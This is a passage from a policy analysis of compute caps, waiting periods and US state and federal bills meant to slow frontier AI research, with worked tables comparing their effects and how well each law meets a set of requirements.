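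A limit on loss could therefore lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Loss figures are also hard to compare because each company tests its models on its own code. A company could appear to stay under a limit by adding untidy code to its test, which would make its model's predictions look worse. An outside body could prevent this by giving every company the same secret test, but Pachocki and Altman name no outside verifier in their essays.

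No single yardstick is enough. Lifland and colleagues propose the most practical combination. They would limit computing power, which companies can control in advance, and use capability tests to decide when to change the limit. If models kept improving too fast under a limit of 30%, the regulator could lower it to 20% without first having to explain how the companies had achieved those improvements.

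### What a share cap does to AI research

It matters whether a cap fixes a share of computing power or an amount. To see why, suppose a hypothetical company has 100 units of computing power, uses 60 for AI research and 40 to serve customers, and triples its total every year.

A disclosure law makes the company publish the 60 but leaves it unchanged. A share cap of 30% halves it, and an absolute cap of 30 units has the same effect on the first day. After that, the two caps diverge:

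| Time since the cap began | Company's total | Research under a disclosure law | Research under a 30% share cap | Research under an absolute cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 7.6 months | 200 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| One year | 300 | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Two years | 900 | 540 | 270 | 30 |

Under the fixed share cap, the company's research computing power returns to 60 units after about 7.6 months, the time its total computing power takes to double. It then grows as fast as before, but stays 7.6 months behind where it would have been. The absolute cap stops the growth of research computing power for as long as the cap lasts.

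The faster the industry grows, the less a given share cap delays the company. The delay would be 12 months if the total doubled each year and six months if it quadrupled.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models safer. With a company's total computing power tripling each year, a cap on the share used for research would have to be 20% to delay the company's research computing power by a year and about 6.7% to delay it by two. The 5% left for research in the example from Lifland and colleagues would delay it by about 27 months.

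An official who can change a share cap can make it work almost like an absolute cap. To hold research at 30 units while the total triples over a year, the official would have to lower the share by about 24% each quarter, from 30% to 23%, 17%, 13% and finally 10%. California's emergency services office could do this under SB 27, which provides for quarterly reviews, but a company could object to every cut.

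The example leaves out better algorithms, which weaken both caps. Suppose they double what researchers can do with a unit of computing power every eight months, the rate Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 for training language models. Research as a whole may improve at a different rate. Under the absolute cap, the company would be doing as much with 30 units after eight months as it had done with 60. Under the share cap, it would need only about four months to recover, because its computing power would be growing too.

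An absolute cap would still slow the company considerably. With no cap, the effective amount of research would grow about 8.5 times in a year, with a factor of three from more chips and 2.8 from better algorithms. The cap would remove the growth from chips and probably slow the growth from algorithms, since researchers need computing power to test new ones. AI agents could counteract this by choosing better experiments, so the same 30 units would produce more.

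A company could also look for ways around a cap. Even if the cap covered all research, the company could pay a smaller firm outside the law's scope to run experiments. If the cap limited research to a share of the company's total computing capacity, renting more chips to serve customers would also increase the research it could do. Renting more chips is not necessarily evasion, because Lifland and colleagues want companies to use more of their capacity for customers, who would benefit while the frontier moved more slowly.

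### How much a waiting period slows the cycle

A waiting period applies at a different stage of the process than a share cap does. A company has to go through it with every new model, while a share cap delays research once.

Suppose a company takes four months to build each model and needs its newest model to build the next. If it stopped all work during the wait, the cycle would lengthen as follows:

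| Wait before using a new model for research | Proposed or adopted by | Length of each cycle | Models in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 months | 6.0 |
| 14 days | Anthropic, voluntarily | 4.5 months | 5.4 |
| 60 days | Amodei, as the lower figure for a law | 6 months | 4.0 |
| 90 days | Amodei, as the higher figure for a law | 7 months | 3.4 |
| Nine months | Lifland and colleagues | 13 months | 1.8 |

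These are the largest effects a wait could have. A real company would keep working with its older models and human researchers, so it would lose less time. If AI did little of the research, a wait would hardly matter. As AI did more of it, the same wait would slow the company more, which suits a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's voluntary wait covers research on making future models more capable, while safety and security staff can use the new model immediately. Parekh reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These are real sacrifices in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei calls the measures experiments, and the company can end them at any time.

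OpenAI's pause in September was also voluntary. Altman and Brockman wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", which is a good reason to doubt that companies will keep slowing down alone. A law would reduce that disadvantage by also slowing their American rivals.

### Enacted laws and pending bills against the requirements

The next table compares the enacted laws and the main bills with the first five requirements. All of them would partly meet the sixth, because they would cover at least the largest American developers but could not bind a Chinese company that stayed out of the American market. "Unclear" means the answer depends on details that, as of 8 December 2026, sponsors had not settled or public descriptions left open.

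| Law or bill | Measurable limit | Duty to stop | Verification | Authority to adjust the limit | Penalty larger than the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (enacted) | Absent | Partly met | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| RAISE Act, New York (enacted) | Absent | Partly met | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SB 315, Illinois (enacted) | Absent | Partly met | Partly met | Absent | Absent |
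| AB 1, California | Absent | Partly met | Met | Absent | Unclear |
| SB 27, California | Met | Met if the cap applies at once | Met | Met | Unclear |
| SB 11, California | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Absent | Partly met | Partly met | Absent | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Unclear |
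| Superintelligence ban (Sanders) | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Unclear | Unclear |

The enacted laws partly meet the second requirement, but only because they make companies follow their own safety plans, which may include a promise to stop. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, are the only part of the three laws that would work for a slowdown almost unchanged. Auditors who can already enter a company to check whether it follows its safety plan could also check how it divides its computing power.

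The San Francisco Focal reports that California's attorney general is monitoring compliance with SB 53. This gives the state some enforcement experience, but checking published documents is much easier than checking what thousands of chips are doing.

AB 1's embedded evaluators would provide the verification that SB 53 lacks and make a cap easier to enforce. If the legislature passed AB 1 but rejected SB 27, California would have most of the means to carry out a slowdown but no law directing it to do so.

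SB 27 comes closest to meeting the requirements, and Mowshowitz thinks it could "seriously slow down" progress in capabilities. That depends on where the cap is set, because a cap of 70% would not have affected the company in the example. The cost of the independent evaluation was also undecided when Josh Becker introduced the bill, according to the Focal.

SB 11 would create a duty to stop, but companies and officials could measure compliance only if the bill defined self-improvement precisely. If the pause covered only AI that improves itself without human intervention, a company might avoid it by having an engineer approve each step without reading it. McNerney's second bill would provide for outside evaluators, so the two bills would work better together.

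Among the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the broadest power over the pace of training, but officials would still have to choose what to measure and set a limit. The MONITOR Act would limit only release, the FRONTIER Act would limit only models that officials find dangerous, and the Sanders ban would cover only superintelligence, so none of these three would control the general pace.

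California's two main bills resemble Amodei's principles more closely than any enacted law does. AB 1 would require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and SB 27 would add a waiting period. Neither bill exactly matches his last principle, a bar on training models whose safety has fallen behind their capabilities, although SB 27 might allow limits on how far capabilities advance.

Legislative delay also weakens a share cap. Most bills that California's legislature passes in 2027 will take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, the company in the example would have about 330 units of computing power, and a 30% cap would allow it 99 units for research, about two thirds more than the 60 it uses now. To bring its research back to 60 units on that date, the state would have to set the cap at about 18%.
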